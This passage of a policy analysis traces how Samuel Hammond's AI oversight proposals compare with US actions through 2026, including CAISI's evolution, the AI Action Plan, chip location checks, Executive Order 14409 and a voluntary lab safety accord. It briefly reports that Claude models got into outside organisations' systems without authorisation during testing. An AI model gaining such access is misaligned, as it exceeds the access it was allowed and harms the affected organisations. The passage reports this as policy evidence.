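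This kind of rule would have its own gaps. If developers released models scoring 64, 68 and 72, the best score would rise by 12 points without anyone having to report, because each gain is only four points. Measuring from the last reported score would fix that. A second company whose model only matched the leader's would also not have to report, although the government would still want to know how well it protected the model from theft. A fixed danger level would cover both companies, and Hammond's wording allows for one, since he offered the state-of-the-art test only as an example.

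A harder problem is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance, so the Biden order could cover planned runs. The developer cannot know the benchmark score until it has trained at least part of the model. Hammond kept the order's phrase about companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, but a company may not know that it is about to build one. It could estimate the score from smaller models or test the new one at intervals during training. The government could also use compute to decide who has to run the tests, and the results to decide who has to disclose more. That would be closer to Hammond's 2023 proposal, in which compute came first and a regulator could add other criteria.

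Good tests also take time to build. AISI announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

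These scores rank models by how well they answer chemistry questions, but officials would still have to decide what score is dangerous. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. If a law relied on a private test like this, a company would have to give outsiders access to its model just to find out whether it had to report.

### From AISI to CAISI

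On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in January that the office would get a new name emphasising innovation and American leadership. Hammond does not appear to have commented publicly on the change, but much of the new remit resembles what he requested in March. The right-hand column below draws on the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name the office has used since autumn 2026.

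| Hammond's request | The centre's remit |
|---|---|
| Voluntary standards and national security tests | Included, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Tests of foreign open-weight models | Assessments of adversaries' systems, including a search for backdoors |
| Promotion of American open-weight models abroad | Work towards US dominance of international standards, but no approval scheme for American models |
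| Compulsory disclosure by frontier developers | Voluntary agreements only |
| A round-the-clock operations centre | Coordination with defence and intelligence agencies, but no such centre |

Hammond got most of what he had asked for that AISI could do under its existing powers. Compulsory disclosure and the operations centre needed action from the president or Congress. The similarities do not show that his filing influenced Lutnick, because other supporters of AISI were making similar arguments.

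Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI would serve industry and national security and abandon AISI's work with universities and civil society. She expected research on bias and discrimination to suffer. Hammond wanted the government to separate those subjects from catastrophic risk, and complained in his filing that people "unhelpfully conflated" AI safety with AI ethics. He would probably consider the narrower focus an improvement. Both could object to CAISI's instruction to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which requires the office to defend the American companies whose models it tests.

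### CAISI's position in 2026

By 2026 CAISI was testing many of the leading companies' models. AISI had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not seen.

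It did this with very little money. Congress approved up to $10 million for CAISI in January 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. It says CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for several of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some to the companies privately, but outsiders can't know.

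CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI temporarily. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, a setback for the public record of AI capabilities that Hammond had proposed. CAISI also had only a minor role when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall reportedly received a briefing on Anthropic's technology, and his office seems to have run its own tests days before the company's models went offline, but Transformer found that senior White House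 and cabinet figures made the decisions.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped the move would bring it more attention and money. Hammond had wanted the National Security Council closely involved in monitoring AI, so he has no reason to object to White House interest in itself. But the operations centre he proposed would have been separate from AISI, which would have kept running its own tests.

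Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the centre harder for a president to abolish. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The centre's work would stay much the same, and it would still need a developer's agreement before testing an unreleased model.

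## Trump's AI Action Plan: praise, omissions and the oversight that followed

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after Hammond sent in his requests. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which has three "pillars". The first and longest covers speeding up innovation, mainly by removing regulation, funding research and getting businesses and agencies to use more AI. The second covers the data centres, chip factories and power supplies that AI needs. The third covers selling American AI abroad, keeping advanced chips from adversaries and testing frontier models for national security risks.

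Under each heading, the administration lists "recommended policy actions" and usually names the agency responsible. Nearly all of them are tasks for the government. The plan requires almost nothing of an AI company that does not sell to the government or take federal research money.

Hammond published his response the next day, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025). He called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" and noted several places where it matched his own advice.

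### His requests and the plan

The requests below come from Hammond's March 2025 filing for the Foundation for American Innovation.

| Subject | Hammond's request | The plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | Fewer rules on energy, manufacturing, health care and other physical industries | A search across all agencies for rules that unnecessarily hinder AI | Adopted |
| Energy and permitting | Faster permits, federal land, emergency powers and exemptions from environmental laws | Faster permits and federal land only | Partly adopted |
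| Scientific data | Open data, robotic laboratories and immediate free access to publications | Disclosure of some datasets and money for automated laboratories | Partly adopted |
| AI use in government | A few general models approved for every agency | A shared set of models for agencies to choose from, and access for staff | Adopted |
| Open-weight models | Government audits of American models and promotion abroad | Support for open models and AI exports, but no audits | Partly adopted |
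| Chip location checks | A study of ways to verify where exported chips are | Instructions to explore location checks | Adopted |
| CAISI testing | Security tests of American and foreign models | Tests of both | Adopted |
| Mandatory disclosure | Compulsory reports from frontier developers | Nothing | Absent |

Hammond liked the open-ended approach to deregulation, which fit his view that most of the obstacles are old rules written for a world without AI. He also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, in which an agency such as the FDA lets researchers and companies try out AI tools under looser rules. He thought the FDA would learn from these experiments how to handle many more new drugs. But agencies can repeal only their own rules, so the plan's review cannot remove the requirement for drug trials that Congress wrote into law.

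Hammond also supported the plan's treatment of state laws. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's AI rules and could limit funding if those rules made the funding less effective. He called this a "reasonable incentive" against a patchwork of laws. The administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not define the term. An agency could therefore withhold money from a state that required frontier labs to report their safety tests, the kind of oversight Hammond wants from the federal government.

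Hammond thought China's shortage of chips was hiding its advantage in energy. He wrote in March that China had added a record 429 gigawatts of generation to its grid in 2024, while American electricity output had barely grown since 2008. If China caught up on chips, it could pull ahead by powering new data centres more easily. He had asked for "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The plan offers federal land but not the special zones. It also proposes new categorical exclusions, which let a type of project skip the full environmental study that federal law would otherwise require.

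Hammond did not get the more drastic measures he had proposed: national security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act and other environmental laws, use of the Defense Production Act to speed up the supply of data centre components, and a "Data Center Czar" to coordinate it all.

Hammond had recommended that the Energy Department build robotic laboratories, at an estimated $20–40 million, to make and test new materials around the clock. The plan supports such laboratories in several scientific fields. It leaves out his request to defend "fair use", the legal doctrine that AI companies rely on when they train models on copyrighted work without permission.

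In March, Hammond doubted that policy could do much to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, because he expected competition between companies to largely decide the outcome. He still wanted money to retrain people whose jobs AI was likely to take. The plan includes retraining and a new office to study AI's effect on jobs, and in July he praised both without repeating his doubt.

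### How a location check works

Hammond's chip proposal was meant to address a shortage of inspectors. According to his filing, the Commerce Department had two export inspection officers for all of China and one for the rest of South-East Asia. They could not visit every data centre that might contain smuggled chips, so he wanted the chips to help verify their own location.

In the method he favoured, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a smuggler there could not get an answer back in less than 30 milliseconds. The chip also needs a secret key, or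 another machine nearby could answer for it. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be slow.

Hammond described the plan's support as "a nod" to the idea, which is about right, because the plan only told officials to explore it. He did not mention that the plan omitted two of his other requests on chips. One was to control Nvidia's H20, which is useful for running reasoning models. The other was to treat remote use of controlled chips through foreign cloud services as an illegal export, which would have closed the loophole he had described to Congress in 2023. Location checks can't close it, because a customer in Shanghai can remotely use chips that are in a Singapore data centre.

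### Surveillance and the government's own AI

Hammond thought the Biden administration had made agencies too cautious about AI, and Trump's plan encouraged them to use it more. Agencies would have to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, "to the maximum extent practicable". He said this reversed the burden of proof, because a chief AI officer would have to justify withholding a tool rather than using it. The change makes sense for drafting letters or searching files, but it leaves open what safeguards an agency needs when software helps decide who gets a benefit or a kidney transplant.

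The one major omission he named was a strategy for protecting privacy and civil liberties. Multimodal models, which process images and sound as well as text, make government surveillance and censorship much cheaper because an agency no longer needs thousands of hours of staff time to search thousands of hours of video. In a March filing, he had asked for a systematic review of how officials could use existing regulatory powers for mass surveillance. His example was a federal recall of Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers do every day.

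The plan mentions surveillance mainly as something Chinese companies promote through international standards. The omission is more serious because the administration was also pushing AI into every agency. Hammond raised the problem in one short paragraph and did not suggest that agencies wait for a review before giving staff the new tools.

He had fewer doubts about the plan's rules on political bias. The administration wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks. It also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective". Hammond said companies could largely meet this test through basic transparency, such as publishing the standing instructions they give their models. Those instructions would show what a company told its model to do, but an official would still have to decide whether the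 model's output was objective.

### Praise for Biden's order and for Trump's plan

Hammond called the plan "a breath of fresh air" compared with the Biden order or the EU's AI Act. In his December 2023 testimony, he had praised the Biden order's focus on dual-use models. The two statements can be consistent, because he already had doubts then about the order's rules for agencies, which Trump's plan changed.

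But in 2025 he was comparing the plan with the whole order. He did not mention that the order had contained the reporting duty he supported, or that he had asked the administration four months earlier to restore it. The plan presents the order's repeal as a victory over "bureaucratic red tape". Hammond contrasted the plan with "sweeping, reactive regulation", although he had defended section 4.2 because it was narrow. His tone had changed more than his views on policy, perhaps partly because a think tank that hopes to influence an administration has a reason to lead with praise.

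### Should sharing be voluntary?

Near the end of his response, Hammond wrote that basic monitoring of the top labs had long been his main recommendation. He thought the labs had been good about sharing information voluntarily so far, but added that their ability to "omit or delay" it "shouldn't even be an option". Taken literally, this rules out a voluntary system, because a company that is free to refuse can also share late or leave things out. Yet in the same section he praised the plan's "pragmatic steps" on frontier oversight, which did not require labs to report.

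Under the plan, CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers. Hammond also welcomed a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, which he described as a way for leading AI companies to report incidents promptly to the government. His description goes further than the plan, under which the centre would share threat information among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. Under a related action, federal agencies would share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies. Neither measure would require a lab to tell the government what its unreleased model could do.

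The administration was stricter about biology. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The same reasoning could apply to AI labs, but while the government can attach conditions to a university's grant, it needs a legal power to demand information from a privately funded lab. Hammond had suggested section 705 of the Defense Production Act in March, but in July he did not say how to make sharing compulsory.

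Voluntary sharing needs no new law, and engineers may speak more freely to officials who cannot punish them. But it is least reliable when a company has the most to lose. Suppose a lab discovers three weeks before a launch that its new model can break into bank networks. If it tells the government, officials may press for a delay, while a rival that does not report a similar finding can launch on time. A duty to report would put both companies in the same position.

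### The order of June 2026

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed intelligence officials in spring 2026 with its ability to find software vulnerabilities. In May, officials drafted an order that would have let companies submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, according to Fortune (2026), but Trump backed off after a last-minute push by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured a 30-day window and voluntary terms, while some others wanted mandatory testing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

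Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the text published by the Federal Register, he told agencies to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
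3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government may see it more than a month before the public does.

Like Hammond's March 2025 proposal, the order uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. But its tests are secret and cover only cyber abilities, whereas Hammond had wanted public scores for how much models could help with weapons. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

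The order also falls short on disclosure by the standard Hammond set in July 2025. A developer can ignore the scheme, or hand over its model two days before the partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. That leaves room for a separate reporting duty like the one in Section 4.2 of the Biden order, which required companies to tell the government about certain models but not to get permission to release them.

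Opinions of the order depended partly on what people compared it with. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) calls it a "small but meaningful shift" because the White House had accepted that government could help make AI secure. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared it with the licensing system that officials had briefly considered. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate AI, which put it at odds with most of the public.

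The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, saw the voluntary approach as a strength. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, its AI director, Yusuf Mahmood, commended Trump for letting security agencies test the most powerful models without holding back innovation. He added that the agencies now had to build the expertise to test them. A compulsory system would also need that expertise, because reports are of little use to an agency if nobody there can assess them.

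### The autumn accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House relied on voluntary commitments again on 29 September, when leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Hammond's 2023 proposal also included outside audits, but a government agency would have overseen them, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's own board. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

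Under one clause, companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures support Hammond's view that the labs were fairly good about reporting, but they cannot show how many incidents a company did not report.

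In July 2025, Hammond said that "extremely powerful, autonomous AI systems" were plausible within 18 months, or by January 2027, with immediate risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Mythos and the testing incidents proved him right about cybersecurity months before that date, but they are not evidence about biosecurity. His forecast was also hard to get wrong, because he said only that such systems were plausible.

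On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members Fortune names are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

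The force includes intelligence and defence officials who report directly to the president, giving it some of the seniority that Hammond wanted for his AI Operations Center. He also wanted the centre to be able to demand information from companies, but Trump had not said what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The members' jobs suggest a broader role for the force, including competition policy and government hiring, and Trump also wanted it to consult consumers and religious organisations.

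When he renamed FAI's programme on 2 November, Hammond said the prospect of AI automating its own research had become "an urgent question of national readiness". He wrote that frontier models were already superintelligent by any commonsense definition, since they could work in large teams for weeks at a time and exploit software flaws that people had missed for decades. He also released a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on web pages. The announcement does not repeat his request for compulsory reporting, but it was meant to introduce the programme, not to set out a full policy agenda.

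Hammond cited the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different* to explain why the new systems need their own policies. Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could work out from the behaviour of a few. Hammond thinks the same is true of neural networks, whose basic design has changed little while their abilities have changed enormously. He made a similar argument in 2023 to defend the compute threshold. If he is right, the developer will usually be the first to find out what a new model can do. In late 2026, developers could still choose whether to tell the government.
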